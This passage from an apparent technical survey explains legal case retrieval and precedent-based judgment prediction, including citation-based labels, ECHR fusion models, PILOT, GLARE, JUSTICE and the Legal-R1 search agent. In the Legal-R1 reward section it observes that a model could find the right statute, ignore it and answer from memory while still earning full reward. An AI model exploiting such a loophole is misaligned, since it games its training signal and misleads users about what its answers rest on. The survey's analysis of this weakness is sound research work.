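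In a store of 1.2 million criminal cases, an average of 68% of LegalSearchLM's first five results involved the right offence, compared with 62% for SAILER, an embedding model designed for legal cases, and 51% for BM25. A stricter test also required cases to match on details that could affect the verdict or sentence, such as the scale of the crime. LegalSearchLM scored 35% on this test and BM25 scored 34%. Inferring elements helped LegalSearchLM find cases involving the right offence, but barely helped it find the closest matches among them.

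GLIER, a system for Chinese criminal cases by Li, Lv and colleagues (2026), predicts the charge first and then the elements, given that charge:

P(charge, elements | facts) = P(charge | facts) · P(elements | facts, charge)

For a fight in a restaurant, for example, the model might predict a charge of affray and elements that include an armed brawl and several participants. A small neural network then scores each stored case using five numbers. Two are the model's confidence in its predicted charge and in its predicted elements. The others are the BM25 score, whether the stored case has the predicted charge, and the share of the predicted elements it contains. If the model predicts four elements and the stored case has three of them, the last number is 0.75.

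On LeCaRD, a Chinese test, GLIER placed at least one relevant case in the top three for 95.5% of queries, compared with 83.8% for KELLER, an earlier system that compares summaries of the crimes. KELLER ranked the relevant cases better as a group, scoring 61.8 to GLIER's 58.6. On a newer version of the test, GLIER led on that measure by less than half a point.

A lawyer can check a predicted charge more easily than an embedding, but a wrong charge misdirects the rest of the search. Criminal law suits this approach unusually well because statutes list the offences. In Ana's case, the elements come from earlier decisions, and the parties may disagree about what they are. A case's elements also don't include which court decided it or whether a later court has overruled it. Some language-model systems use the deciding court to rerank results.

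### Citations as evidence of relevance

Training and testing a retriever both require labels that show which cases are relevant to which. A store of 10,000 cases has about 50 million pairs, far too many for lawyers to read. Most researchers in common law countries therefore label a case as relevant if the judgment cites it. Programs can collect these citations with little human effort, though they make some errors. In a sample of 120 Strasbourg judgments, a program used by T.Y.S.S and colleagues found 89% of the citations, and 86% of those it extracted were correct.

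Judges cite cases for many reasons besides similar facts. In one Canadian judgment that Cho and colleagues quote, the court had to establish the law of Cameroon, but it cited a case for the general standard for reviewing procedural fairness. That precedent might have nothing to do with Cameroon, so a retriever trained on the citation could learn to connect two cases with unrelated facts. Feng and colleagues also point to studies finding that judges more often cite judges from their own political party. Search engines may reinforce such habits, since judges might cite whatever case appears at the top of their results.

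Judges also leave out many relevant cases, because one citation is often enough to establish a rule that dozens of judgments repeat. *Legal Case Document Similarity* (2022) reports that legal experts considered almost all of its system's top three uncited recommendations suitable to cite.

Rampisela and colleagues used an earlier study in which two legal experts had judged the top ten search results for each query. In the data covering 2018 to 2021, both experts agreed that the paragraph contained the rule at issue in 409 query-paragraph pairs. Only 78 of those pairs were recorded citations, so about four fifths of the relevant paragraphs were uncited. This suggests that missing labels are common, although the set was small and selected by a search engine, and the experts' agreement was only moderate.

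A relevant case that the labels mark as irrelevant is a disguised positive. It causes particular trouble in contrastive training, the usual way to adapt an embedding model. Cho and colleagues gave their model one cited case and seven uncited ones for each query, and trained it to reduce this loss:

loss = −log [A / (A + B₁ + … + B₇)]

A is e raised to the power s · cos(query, cited case), and each B is the same quantity for an uncited case. The fixed number s sets how strongly differences in similarity count. Training makes A larger and the Bs smaller, which moves the query closer to the cited case and further from the uncited ones. Uncited cases that are obviously irrelevant add little to training, so Cho and colleagues drew the seven from BM25's top 50. Those are also the cases most likely to be relevant despite being uncited, and when they are, training pushes good precedents away from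 the query.

Ngo and colleagues tried to avoid this by dropping uncited candidates whose scores came too close to those of cited cases. This probably removes some relevant cases that were simply not cited, but it also removes irrelevant cases that closely resemble relevant ones, from which the model could learn most. T.Y.S.S and colleagues found that choosing more difficult uncited cases did not help for the European Court of Human Rights, and one reason could be that some of those cases were in fact relevant.

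Experts can label cases for relevance directly, as they did for the LeCaRD dataset, but they read only a selection. Three word-matching methods chose the 100 candidates for each of LeCaRD's 107 queries, so a relevant case that all three missed has no label. Some models that predict case outcomes don't need relevance labels, because the retriever and the classifier are trained together.

### How well retrieval works

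The best F1 at COLIEE rose from 0.3353 in 2025 to 0.4220 in 2026. The 2025 winning team, JNLP, reached 0.4126 in 2026. The test cases change every year, so the scores are not strictly comparable, but the improvement is large. Even so, the 2026 winner had a precision and a recall of about 0.42, which means that more than half of the cases it returned were wrong and it missed more than half of the cited ones.

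Ngo and colleagues also measured how many cited cases their embedding search found before reranking. These are the results for one of their two models, E5-Mistral:

| Length of the list | Share of cited cases on it |
|---|---|
| 1 | 11% |
| 5 | 33% |
| 10 | 45% |
| 50 | 71% |
| 100 | 79% |
| 200 | 85% |

The top 200 contained about 85% of the cited cases, and the final answer contained 42%, so reranking and the cutoff lost roughly half of what the search found. Cho and colleagues saw a similar pattern in a test on their training data. Their system missed 1,274 of 1,643 citations. Exactly half of the missed cases never reached the list of 200, and the other half reached it but ranked too low. The system's confidence was a poor guide to whether it was right, since 598 of its 762 wrong answers had a score above 0.9.

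The test is easier than a real search in two respects. The official test collection had only 1,848 documents, so a list of 200 covers more than a tenth of it. The query is also a finished judgment. The organisers remove the name of the cited case but leave the judge's reasoning, including the point for which the judge cited it. The Canadian judgment that discusses Cameroon even keeps the cited case's official reference number. T.Y.S.S and colleagues argue that queries should contain only the facts, since nobody has the reasoning before the court decides. Disguised positives have the opposite effect and lower the score, because the test counts these useful cases as errors.

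*UK-PRBENCH* (Premasiri and Ranasinghe, 2026) tested whether embedding models could find the specific paragraph that a British judgment cited. Each model received the citing paragraph with the citation removed and searched 8,739 candidate paragraphs. The best model ranked the right paragraph first in 54% of cases. A different model, which also received the neighbouring paragraphs, ranked it in the top 50 in 93% of cases. These results may understate what is possible, because the test included neither BM25 nor rerankers. The effect of training varied widely, as the same procedure raised one model's rate of ranking the right paragraph first from 29% to 54% and lowered another's from 36% to 3%.

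A language model could choose the relevant cases from a longer list. *TriBench-Ko* (2026), a set of tests based on Korean court work, examined this step by giving 13 language models a set of facts, some candidate cases and a proposed selection, which they had to judge correct or incorrect. This was the hardest of its four tasks, with an average F1 of 0.534. When the wrong selections left out a relevant case, the average fell to 0.293. If half the selections are correct, a model that always answers "yes" scores 0.33 on this measure, so the models seem to have accepted most incomplete selections. Most of the 13 were small, and the newest was GPT-5.4, so current models may do better.

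*AutoLAW* (Mahari, 2021) reports a much higher figure, with the right passage among its model's top ten suggestions 96% of the time. The model predicted which passage a US federal judge had quoted, but it could choose only from the 5,000 most frequently quoted passages, about a third of one percent of the 1.5 million that judges had quoted from earlier decisions. Each appeared at least 26 times in the training data, so the model could learn where judges typically use it. The model also received the text on both sides of the missing quotation and parts of the opinion's introduction and conclusion. Ana's lawyer has no such text, and her coat case may have been cited only once or never. The model also could not suggest a new decision, because its 5,000 outputs were fixed.

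### When the leading case is missing

Later steps cannot easily recover a case that retrieval misses, because a reranker only reorders the candidates it receives. *Re-Ranking Through an Attribution Lens* gives an example in which the crucial passage ranked 46th, so a system that kept only the first ten results would have lost it.

Suppose the retriever misses the coat decision and returns a case in which a garage did not have to pay because the customer had agreed to leave a car outside. A predictor that relies on this case may predict that Ana will lose, and a language model may write a persuasive argument for the mechanic. Checking the citation would not reveal the problem, because the garage case is real, supports the argument and may still be good law. The system cannot follow or distinguish the coat decision without receiving it. Removing the garage case to see whether the answer changes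 would show only how much the answer depended on that case.

In court, Ana's lawyer would probably point out the missing precedent. A system working alone could return more cases, but most of them would be irrelevant. A list of 50 contains 71% of the cited cases. Since a judgment cites about four, the list has about three useful cases and 47 others, though some of the 47 may be disguised positives. The predictor or language model that receives the list must then select which cases to use.

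## Adding retrieved cases to a trained outcome predictor

Some researchers had already combined a retriever with an outcome predictor when Valvoda and Cotterell published their proposal in 2024. The most detailed comparison of ways to do this, *Incorporating Precedents for Legal Judgement Prediction on European Court of Human Rights*, came out the same year from a team at the Technical University of Munich. It adds a case store to the basic Strasbourg predictor. For each past case, the store holds an embedding of the facts and ten binary labels showing which articles the court found violated, but none of the court's reasoning.

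### A retriever trained on claims

The retriever has the same design as the predictor without its classifier. The researchers trained it on 50,000 pairs of cases, so that the similarity of two embeddings would match the overlap between the articles the applicants had claimed:

overlap = number of articles claimed in both cases / number claimed in at least one

loss = average of (h(x) · h(y) − overlap)²

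Here h(x) and h(y) are the embeddings of the two cases, and their dot product, h(x) · h(y), measures similarity as the cosine does, but without dividing by the embeddings' lengths. If one applicant claimed Articles 3 and 6 and another claimed Articles 6 and 10, the overlap is 1/3, and training moves h(x) · h(y) towards 1/3.

The team compared claims instead of violations so that the retriever would also return cases in which an applicant claimed the same article and lost. They acknowledge that this is a coarse measure of relevance. One applicant may complain under Article 6 that a trial took ten years, and another that the judge was biased. The claimed articles match perfectly, but neither case helps much with the other. The team avoided using the judges' own citations because of disguised positives, which are relevant cases that the judges did not cite.

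### Mixing in the outcomes of the nearest cases

The simplest way to use the retrieved cases leaves the predictor as it is. For each article, the program calculates a second probability from the outcomes of the nearest stored cases and mixes it with the predictor's own:

p_cases = sum of e^(−d/τ) over the retrieved cases with a violation / sum of e^(−d/τ) over all retrieved cases

p_final = λ · p_predictor + (1 − λ) · p_cases

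The distance between the embeddings of the present case and a retrieved case is d. Nearer cases count for more, and the temperature τ controls how much more. The predictor's share of the final answer is λ, which is between 0 and 1.

Suppose an applicant says that police beat him, and the predictor gives a violation of Article 3 a probability of only 0.40. The retriever returns three cases, and the temperature is 1:

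| Retrieved case | Distance | Outcome | e^(−distance) | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | Violation | 0.368 | 0.665 |
| B | 2 | No violation | 0.135 | 0.245 |
| C | 3 | Violation | 0.050 | 0.090 |

Cases A and C together put the probability of a violation at about 0.755. With λ at one half, the final probability is 0.5 × 0.40 + 0.5 × 0.755, or about 0.578, and the prediction changes from no violation to violation. If the retriever had missed case A, B and C alone would have given 0.269, the final probability would have been 0.334, and the prediction would not have changed. A higher temperature makes the shares more equal. At a temperature of 10, the three cases give 0.668, close to the two thirds that a simple count would give.

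### Letting the predictor weigh the cases

Interpolation combines two finished answers, and the predictor never learns to use the retrieved cases. The Munich team therefore built a fusion module that changes the embedding of the present case before it reaches the classifier:

a = softmax((h · W_q) · (K · W_k)ᵀ / √d)

h_new = h + g(a · V · W_v)

In these formulas, h is the embedding of the present case, K contains the embeddings of the retrieved cases, and V contains their rows of outcomes. The three grids W_q, W_k and W_v are adjustable weights. The module scores each retrieved case against the present case. Dividing by √d, where d is now the length of the lists being compared, keeps long lists from producing extreme scores. Softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total. This gives the attention weights, a, which add up to 1.

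So far this resembles interpolation, except that training determines which differences between two cases matter. The module then averages the outcomes using the attention weights. A small network, g, converts the average into a list the same length as h, and the module adds this list to h. The full version repeats the process in four layers, each starting from the previous layer's result, and was trained with seven retrieved cases.

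### Training the two parts together

At first the team froze the predictor's encoder and the retriever, so training changed only the new module. The table gives the results for violated articles. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each article, and micro-F1 is a single score computed over all articles together.

| Design | Macro-F1 | Micro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| No precedents | 64.18 | 70.42 |
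| Interpolation | 66.84 | 69.81 |
| Fusion with a plain average of outcomes, both parts frozen | 67.25 | 71.32 |
| Fusion with one attention layer, both frozen | 68.19 | 71.26 |
| Fusion with four attention layers, both frozen | 68.66 | 72.17 |
| Predictor trained, retriever frozen | 65.69 | 70.88 |
| Both trained | 68.29 | 71.65 |
| Both trained, with an extra loss for the retriever | 69.12 | 71.74 |

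Training the predictor while the retriever stayed frozen lowered macro-F1 from 68.66 to 65.69, though this was still better than using no precedents. The team attributes the drop to the two sets of embeddings drifting apart. Training changes what each position in the predictor's embeddings represents, but the stored cases keep their old embeddings. When the module compares the two, a small distance no longer indicates a similar case. The average overlap in claims between the present and retrieved cases also fell, from 0.63 to 0.59. A frozen retriever should return the same cases as before, so the program probably used the predictor's changing embedding for the search as well.

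Training both parts on the prediction loss repaired most of the damage. The team then added a loss that trains the retriever to agree with the attention weights. It is a KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of shares is from another:

loss = sum over the retrieved cases of a · log(a / s)

Here a is a case's attention weight, combined across the layers, and s is its share of the retriever's similarity scores. If the attention weights for three cases are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the retriever's shares are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, the loss is about 0.18, and it would be zero if the two sets matched. This loss changes only the retriever, and the program recalculates the stored embeddings after each pass through the training data.

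The idea of training a retriever on a model's attention scores comes from question answering. In *Distilling Knowledge from Reader to Retriever for Question Answering*, Izacard and Grave (2020) cut the number of passages given to a model from 100 to 10. The model's score fell from 48.2 to 42.9 when an ordinary retriever chose the ten, but only to 46.8 when they were chosen using the model's own attention scores. In *Unveiling the Magic* (2024), however, the attention scores of a model without suitable training failed to pick out the key information, and the retriever learned less from them. The Munich team began with a trained predictor, which should help, but the retriever still learns to find cases that the predictor already weights heavily, whether or not a lawyer would choose them.

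### Where the improvement came from

Adding precedents raised macro-F1 by 4.94 points in total. A plain average of the retrieved outcomes accounts for 3.07 of those points, so attention, extra layers and joint training together contributed less than two. The final step raised macro-F1 from 68.66 to 69.12, a gain small enough to be chance, and slightly lowered micro-F1.

The team concludes that rarer articles benefited most. This is plausible because macro-F1, which gives rare articles more weight, rose far more than micro-F1, which gained 1.32 points. The study reports no scores for individual articles, but it does include a stricter macro-F1 that counts an article only in cases where the applicant claimed it. This score rose from 62.02 to 67.79. A model can raise it by learning which claims fail, but also by predicting a violation more often when it recognises the topic of a rare article.

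Chalkidis and Kementchedjhieva (2023), in *Retrieval-augmented Multi-label Text Classification*, found a similar pattern with an earlier cross-attention design. On Strasbourg cases, macro-F1 rose from 61.0 to 64.8 while micro-F1 fell from 70.0 to 69.3. They showed directly that retrieval helps with rare labels, though on medical records. They also compared ways of representing the retrieved documents on European Union legislation, which their model sorted by topic. Macro-F1 was 46.3 without retrieval, 51.0 with embeddings of the retrieved texts and 50.9 with only their labels. The labels alone were thus almost as useful as the embeddings, which themselves carry much information about the labels.

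In *Exploring Selective Retrieval-Augmentation for Long-Tail Legal Text Classification*, Mao (2025) added retrieved text only to training examples with rare labels. This improved both micro-F1 and macro-F1, but the texts were contract clauses and terms of service, so the task did not involve predicting court decisions.

A Chinese design did the opposite of the Munich one and used the facts of past cases without their outcomes. Zhang and Dou (2023), in *Case Retrieval for Legal Judgment Prediction in Legal Artificial Intelligence*, predicted the statute, the charge and the prison term in criminal cases. Their store held twenty cases for each charge under each statute. The program found the five closest to the present case, averaged their embeddings and attached the result to the embedding of the present case:

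z = [z_present ; average of z₁ to z₅]

On the smaller of two datasets, the program's F1 for charges was 0.8596, compared with 0.8512 for the best competing model. Its F1 for prison terms was lower than the competitor's (0.3431 against 0.3656). When both models used BERT as their encoder, their scores for charges were almost equal (0.9022 for the program and 0.9010 for the competitor). Part of the problem may be that the program averages the embeddings of the five cases it retrieves. It picks those cases because their embeddings are close to that of the present case, so the average is likely to be close to it too and to add little.

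### Giving recent cases more weight

In *PILOT*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2024) took account of a precedent's age. They gathered 14,138 Strasbourg cases, had GPT-3.5 summarise them, and first measured how much time matters. A plain BERT predictor reached an F1 of 0.796 when they split the cases at random into training and test sets, but only 0.677 when they trained it on the oldest cases and tested it on the newest. A random split lets the model learn from judgments that came after those it has to predict. The court's caseload had also changed. Violations of the right to a fair trial fell from 61% of the training cases to 36% of the test cases, while violations of the ban on torture rose from 13% to 28%.

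PILOT, their own model, excludes future cases from the search and lowers the similarity of old ones:

similarity = cosine / (1 + age / (α · 3,000))

Age appears to mean the number of cases in the dataset between the two decisions, and 3,000 is the size of the set used to choose settings. The best value of α was 2, so a precedent that is 6,000 cases older has its similarity halved. At that age, a close match with a cosine of 0.8 drops to 0.4 and ranks below a recent case with a cosine of 0.5.

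Age is a rough substitute for authority. The formula favours last year's decision over a judgment from the 1970s, even if the older judgment is still the leading case on its point and a later court has already overruled the newer one.

The program then combines the outcomes of the retrieved cases, a step the researchers call evidence fusion:

evidence = sum of e^similarity · outcomes / sum of e^similarity

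The model attaches the evidence, one number per article, to the embedding of the present case. In one published example, the court had found violations of Articles 6 and 13. The five retrieved cases had similarities between 0.364 and 0.597, which the formula turns into weights between 0.18 and 0.23. The evidence is 0.64 for Article 13, 0.55 for Article 6, 0.45 for Article 3 and 0.18 for Article 5. The two correct articles score highest, but the weights are so similar that the evidence is nearly an unweighted average over the five cases. A separate small network adjusts the prediction for each article according to the date, without using precedents.

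PILOT reached an F1 of 0.715, compared with 0.694 for the best competing model, which used a training method designed to protect rare labels. Retrieval explains only part of this lead. In a separate test, removing retrieval lowered PILOT's score from 0.712 to 0.701, while removing the date adjustment lowered it to 0.697. Scores across five runs of the full model had a standard deviation of 0.008, so the 0.011 drop from removing retrieval is hard to tell from chance.

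PILOT also had newer information than most of the models it was compared with. During testing, it could retrieve earlier cases from the test period and their outcomes, while the other trained predictors had been trained only on older cases. The test is realistic, since a lawyer would have those recent judgments too, and it shows the benefit of a case store that can be updated without retraining the model. But some of the improvement may come from newer data rather than a better way of using precedents.

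### Outcomes without reasons

None of these models receives a precedent's ratio, the legal reasoning behind its outcome. For example, a predictor working on Ana's dispute would receive only an embedding of the garage case's facts and the result "does not have to pay". The embedding might encode the customer's agreement to leave the car outside, but nothing in the design marks that fact as decisive. The Munich team calls its use of facts and outcomes alone potentially "sub-optimal" and suggests that future models also use the courts' arguments.

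The models can also make predictions without using the precedents. The fusion module adds the output of the network g to the embedding of the present case, so if g outputs zeros, the prediction is the same as the old predictor's. PILOT's classifier can likewise give the evidence a weight of zero, and interpolation with λ = 1 leaves out the retrieved cases. The higher scores show that precedents change some predictions, but any single prediction may rest entirely on the facts of the present case. Other designs force the prediction to depend on the selected cases.

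Attention weights do not show which predictions those are, because they always add up to 1, even if all seven retrieved cases are irrelevant or the module then adds almost nothing to the embedding. Interpolation is easier to inspect, since anyone can recalculate the answer without case A, but it scored lower than every fusion design except the one with mismatched embeddings.

Valvoda and Cotterell found that predictors' use of past cases barely matched the judges' citations. The Munich study and PILOT both report better predictions with retrieval, but neither measures whether retrieval improves that match. Both also use facts that the court finalised after its decision.

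Two members of the Munich team have since applied a related design to judges. In *Towards Explainable Adjudicative Variance*, Sójka, Steffek and Grabmair (2026) predicted the results of 13,937 UK Employment Tribunal decisions from the case text and the judge's identity. For each possible outcome, a gate calculates a number between 0 and 1 and multiplies the judge's embedding by it before the model adds the embedding to the text. The best version reached a macro-F1 of 65.21, 5.1 points higher than the best language model that received the judge's identity in its prompt. A similar gate for precedents would at least show how much of their content the model lets through.

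Most later work on precedents uses language models instead of classifiers. *NyayaRAG* (2025) gives a language model the facts of an Indian case together with retrieved statutes and precedents, and reports better predictions than with the case text alone. One method tested in *GLARE* (2025) adds five retrieved Chinese cases to the model's instructions, but again includes only their facts and labels.

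### How much past outcomes can predict

Lera, Firouzi and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation*, tested whether the outcomes of similar cases help predict a case's outcome, without using facts written after the decision. They used 102,721 American civil cases and made a new forecast at each filing, based only on the documents filed so far. For each forecast, the program found the 10, 50 and 1,000 most similar cases that had ended before the current one began, and calculated how often the plaintiff had won in each group.

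Those win rates were the five most important of the model's 98 inputs. A model with only basic information, such as the area of law and the types of parties, predicted the right result (win, loss or settlement) 58% of the time. Adding the similar cases, the content of the documents and the records of judges and law firms raised this to only 61%. Accuracy improved by up to nine points in easy and moderately difficult cases but not in the hardest, where lawyers most need help. This difference is partly a result of the method, because the researchers defined a hard case as one in which the full model was uncertain.

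Past outcomes also help predict amounts of money. When the Strasbourg court finds a violation, it can award compensation for suffering, and no published formula determines the sum. In *How Much is a Human Right Worth?*, Pu, Gonzalez-Salzberg and colleagues (2026) predicted these awards in 2,897 recent cases. Always guessing the median award from the training data gave an average error of €11,006. Guessing the median award of similar earlier cases reduced the error to about €10,200. The best trained model's error was €9,881, which was not significantly better.

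Pu and colleagues also gave four language models up to five earlier cases, including the awards and the court's reasons for them. The average error of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 rose from €16,266 to €22,051, and two other models also did worse. Only GPT-OSS-20B improved, from €16,748 to €11,674. Each result comes from a single run, but supplying the reasons does not ensure that a model will use them well.

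In an experiment outside the courts, Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of a past case's outcome from that of its facts. For *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions*, they wrote 65 borderline requests for refunds, repairs and similar benefits under the policies of nine companies and agencies. They showed language models each request with three nearly identical past cases and changed only the recorded decisions. Switching the decisions from "deny" to "approve" raised DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's approval rate by 39.1 percentage points. Telling the model that past decisions might be wrong reduced the effect to 21.8 points. When a keyword search chose the past cases, reversing their recorded decisions still moved the model's answers by 24.9 points, so an error in the case store can spread to new decisions.

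Three smaller Claude and GPT models also followed the recorded decisions, while Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6.1 Sol did not. With only the facts of the past cases shown, all six models unexpectedly approved the new request 13 to 41 points less often when the past cases clearly deserved approval than when they clearly deserved denial. The models may be comparing the new request with the past cases. A guest whose hot water ran out after ten minutes seems to have little to complain about next to one who had no water at all.

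## Language models that search for cases while they reason

A predictor with a built-in retriever receives the same number of past cases for every dispute, whereas a language model can search, read the results and search again if a question is still open. Researchers developed this approach gradually, and the first systems only pasted similar cases into the model's prompt.

*Precedent-Enhanced Legal Judgment Prediction with LLM and Domain-Model Collaboration* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) describes one of these early systems, PLJP, which was built for Chinese criminal cases. A small trained model such as BERT first proposes three possible charges. A retriever then finds the most similar stored case for each charge, and GPT-3.5 compares the three cases with the present one and picks a charge. In one example, a defendant rented cars and sold them. BERT predicted contract fraud, probably because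 the facts mentioned a contract. PLJP correctly chose ordinary fraud, since the contract was only a means of getting the cars.

PLJP predicted the correct charge in 94.2% of cases too recent to be in the language model's training data, compared with 83.5% when the researchers left out the precedents. Removing the list of candidate charges lowered accuracy even more, to 42.3%. Asking the model to explain its choice lowered accuracy to 80.7%.

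### Storing reasons with the cases

PLJP finishes its search before the language model starts comparing charges, whereas *GLARE* lets the model request material while it reasons. The model writes a marker around its query. A program detects the marker, pauses the model, runs the search and inserts the results into the text, and the model then continues.

The model has three tools. One adds charges that are easy to confuse with those the model has already proposed, including charges that often occur together in real cases. Another finds five precedents, and the third searches the web for official legal interpretations. The model does about five rounds of reasoning per case.

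GLARE also stores an explanation with each precedent's facts and result. Before testing, a language model was given each past case, the correct charge and several similar charges, and it wrote why the correct charge applied and the others did not. For a robbery, the explanation might be that the defendant used force against the victim, whereas snatching only requires grabbing the property. This is closer to a ratio than the outcome alone, but it isn't the court's own reasoning. Because the model was given the correct charge, its reasons may be plausible without being the ones that persuaded the judges.

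The researchers tested GLARE on 1,000 cases, using QwQ-32B, a reasoning model with 32 billion weights:

| Version | Correct charge |
|---|---|
| QwQ-32B alone | 82.5% |
| QwQ-32B with five pasted precedents (facts and results only) | 89.4% |
| Full GLARE | 89.7% |
| GLARE without precedents | 80.0% |
| GLARE without web search | 89.6% |
| GLARE without the added charges | 89.6% |

Precedents account for nearly all the improvement. Removing them lowers performance by 9.7 percentage points, while removing the search for legal interpretations lowers it by 0.1. Accuracy in predicting the right article of the criminal code also falls much more without precedents (from 91.3% to 81.6%) than without web search (to 90.4%). Statutes may still matter, but looking them up adds little, probably because the model learned much of the criminal code in training.

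The full system beats simple pasting by only three cases in 1,000. The advantage is larger for rare charges and charges that are easy to confuse, where accuracy rises from 84.6% to 90.7%. Explanations of rejected charges should help most in these cases, but the gain can't be attributed to them alone, because the full system also has the other two tools and no version kept the precedents while removing only their explanations. For ordinary cases, the facts and results of similar cases work nearly as well as the full system. Similarly, a plain average of past outcomes produced most of the improvement in the Munich team's Strasbourg predictor.

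### Reaching a conclusion before writing

A precedent can also mislead the model that reads it. Wu, Zhang and Li tested this in *JUSTICE* (2026) with a system that follows fixed steps to write whole judgments in Chinese criminal cases. A retriever finds relevant statutes and one precedent, and a program extracts the precedent's facts, charge, statutes, prison term and fine. A language model then predicts the same legal elements for the present case as an intermediate conclusion. Finally, another language model writes the judgment from the present case's facts, this conclusion and the full precedent.

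The researchers scored prison terms by how close they came to the real ones:

score = 1 − |predicted term − actual term| / the longer of the two

Predicting 12 months when the court imposed 18 gives 0.67. The table shows the average scores with Qwen2.5-7B, a language model with 7 billion weights, when the researchers removed retrieval, the intermediate conclusion or both:

| | No intermediate conclusion | With intermediate conclusion |
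|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 0.675 | 0.653 |
| With retrieval | 0.553 | 0.709 |

Without the intermediate step, retrieval made the prison terms much less accurate, possibly because the model copied the term from the precedent. In the study's example, a defendant had set up a gambling machine and also owned two illegal guns. The retrieved precedent was a casino case with no guns and a six-month sentence. A system that wrote the judgment directly also imposed six months and convicted the defendant only of running a casino, while JUSTICE included the firearms offence and imposed 18 months.

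Retrieval without the conclusion still improved charge prediction, raising F1 from 0.938 to 0.955. Similar cases usually share a charge, so copying it is often safe, but the right prison term depends on details that differ between them. The benefit of combining retrieval with the conclusion also depends on the model. Baichuan2-7B scored 0.688 on prison terms with the conclusion alone, and adding retrieval raised this only to 0.698.

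Wu, Zhang and Li also removed individual kinds of material from the intermediate step. The system became worse at naming the applicable articles when they removed the retrieved statutes, and worse at predicting the charge when they removed the precedent's charge. Each kind of material therefore helped mainly with the information it contained.

### How Legal-R1 chooses what to look up

JUSTICE always searches once. In *Legal-R1*, Pang, Han and colleagues (2026) trained a model to choose how often and where to search. Their system, released in October 2026, answers questions about Chinese law and divides the work among three agents. All three start from Qwen3-8B, an open language model with 8 billion weights, but only the first receives further training.

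The Lawyer agent reads the question, writes down what is missing and chooses one of three actions:

- **Statute** searches about 49,500 articles of laws and judicial interpretations, which are official rulings on how to apply a law.
- **Precedent** searches 53,277 criminal judgments.
- **Stop** ends the search.

After each search, the Lawyer agent reads the results and chooses its next step. It can reword a failed query or switch to the other collection. The Legal Assistant agent searches with a combination of BM25 and embeddings, then filters and summarises the results. When the Lawyer agent stops, the Judge agent receives the question with the full record of searches and writes the answer.

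In an idealised example, a user asks whether a friend who misses a court's 25-day deadline to repay a debt will automatically go on a public blacklist. The Lawyer agent looks up the article that sets the conditions, then one on the debtor's ability to pay, then one on exceptions. Its last search, for a precedent, finds a case about a debtor who deliberately refused to pay. The answer is no, because blacklisting depends on whether the debtor can pay but refuses. The answer lists two of the articles as its legal basis but omits the precedent, so a reader cannot tell whether the case affected it.

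The Legal Assistant reduces each precedent to a summary of about 150 words and is instructed to emphasise similarities with the present case. This makes the summary easy to use but could hide a reason to distinguish the precedent. A summary of the garage case written for Ana's dispute might mention the unattended vehicle but omit the customer's agreement to leave it outside. Summaries do help overall, since removing them lowered the score on LawBench, a collection of Chinese legal tasks, from 57.36 to 52.95.

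### Balancing relevance, authority and variety

Before summarising the precedents, Legal-R1 selects them one at a time with this formula:

base = α · relevance + (1 − α) · authority

score = base − β · (highest sentence similarity to any case already selected)

sentence similarity = 1 − |S₁ − S₂| / d

Relevance comes from the retriever. Authority is 1.10 for a high court, 1.05 for an intermediate court and 1.00 for a local court. S₁ and S₂ measure the severity of the two sentences, and d scales the difference between them. (The original formula adds a tiny number to d to avoid dividing by zero.) The settings α and β control how much relevance, authority and variety count.

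Severity is roughly the number of days in prison, counting 30 days per month. A suspended sentence counts for a fifth of its length, and fines add a little. Three years in prison scores 1,080. If suspended, the same sentence scores 216, close to the 224 for six months of detention with a fine of 10,000 yuan.

Suppose α is 0.5, β is 0.2 and d is 720, the largest difference in severity among three candidates:

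| Case | Relevance | Authority | Prison term | Base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 1.00 | 3 years | 0.900 |
| B | 0.78 | 1.00 | 3 years | 0.890 |
| C | 0.70 | 1.05 | 1 year | 0.875 |

The program selects A first. B has the same sentence as A, so it loses the full 0.2 and drops to 0.690. C loses nothing and takes second place, although B is more relevant.

The Judge agent therefore receives a range of possible sentences, but the range may not show which one is normal. If forty of fifty similar thefts led to about a year in prison, that agreement would be useful to a judge, but the formula treats it as repetition. The result also depends heavily on d. A death sentence has a severity of 100,000, so if d covered the whole range of punishments, one year and fifteen years in prison would count as about 95% similar.

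Authority has a small effect in this example. Coming from a higher court adds only 0.025 to C's score, although the program may rescale these values. Few cases benefit, since local courts decided 93% of the cases in the store and high courts decided 195. Pang and colleagues intend authority as a mild preference, so a local decision can still rank first if it is more relevant.

### Training the Lawyer agent

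The Lawyer agent first learned by imitation. A teacher model worked through legal questions with the same search tools, and the Lawyer agent learned to reproduce its reasoning and queries. Training ignored the text of the retrieved statutes and cases:

loss = −sum of m · log p

Here p is the probability the model gives to each piece of text, and m is 0 for retrieved text and 1 for everything else. This encourages the model to learn how to search instead of memorising the search results.

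The next stage was reinforcement learning, in which a model makes repeated attempts and training makes the better ones more likely. The Lawyer agent tried each question eight times. A method called Group Relative Policy Optimization compared the reward for each attempt with the others:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

An attempt with a positive advantage becomes more likely in future, and one with a negative advantage becomes less likely. The reward combines seven terms:

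R = 1.00 · R_acc + 0.08 · R_align + 0.32 · R_gain + 0.20 · R_query + R_fmt − ρ − 0.08 · KL

| Term | What it measures |
|---|---|
| R_acc | How well the final answer matches the reference answer |
| R_align | How closely the search steps match the teacher's |
| R_gain | Whether the retrieved material supports the reference answer |
| R_query | The quality of the search queries |
| R_fmt | Whether the model used the required format |
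| ρ | Excessive length and repeated searches |
| KL | How far the model has moved from a reference version of itself |

The final answer counts most toward the reward. If each score runs from 0 to 1, a correct answer earns 1.00 on its own, while perfect searches followed by a wrong answer earn at most 0.60 from the three search terms. R_gain comes closest to rewarding good evidence, but it compares the evidence with the reference answer, not with the reasons the model gives. A model could find the right statute, answer from memory without using it, and still earn the full R_gain score.

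### Architecture and model size

Pang and colleagues tested Legal-R1 on LawBench and LexEval, another collection of Chinese legal tasks. They scored each in two ways, with its usual measures and with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a large language model, as a grader. The average of the four scores was 60.28 out of 100:

| System | Average score |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no retrieval | 27.85 |
| Qwen3-8B with training, no retrieval | 45.88 |
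| GPT-5.4-Mini, no retrieval | 56.87 |
| Qwen3-8B with plain retrieval, no training | 55.91 |
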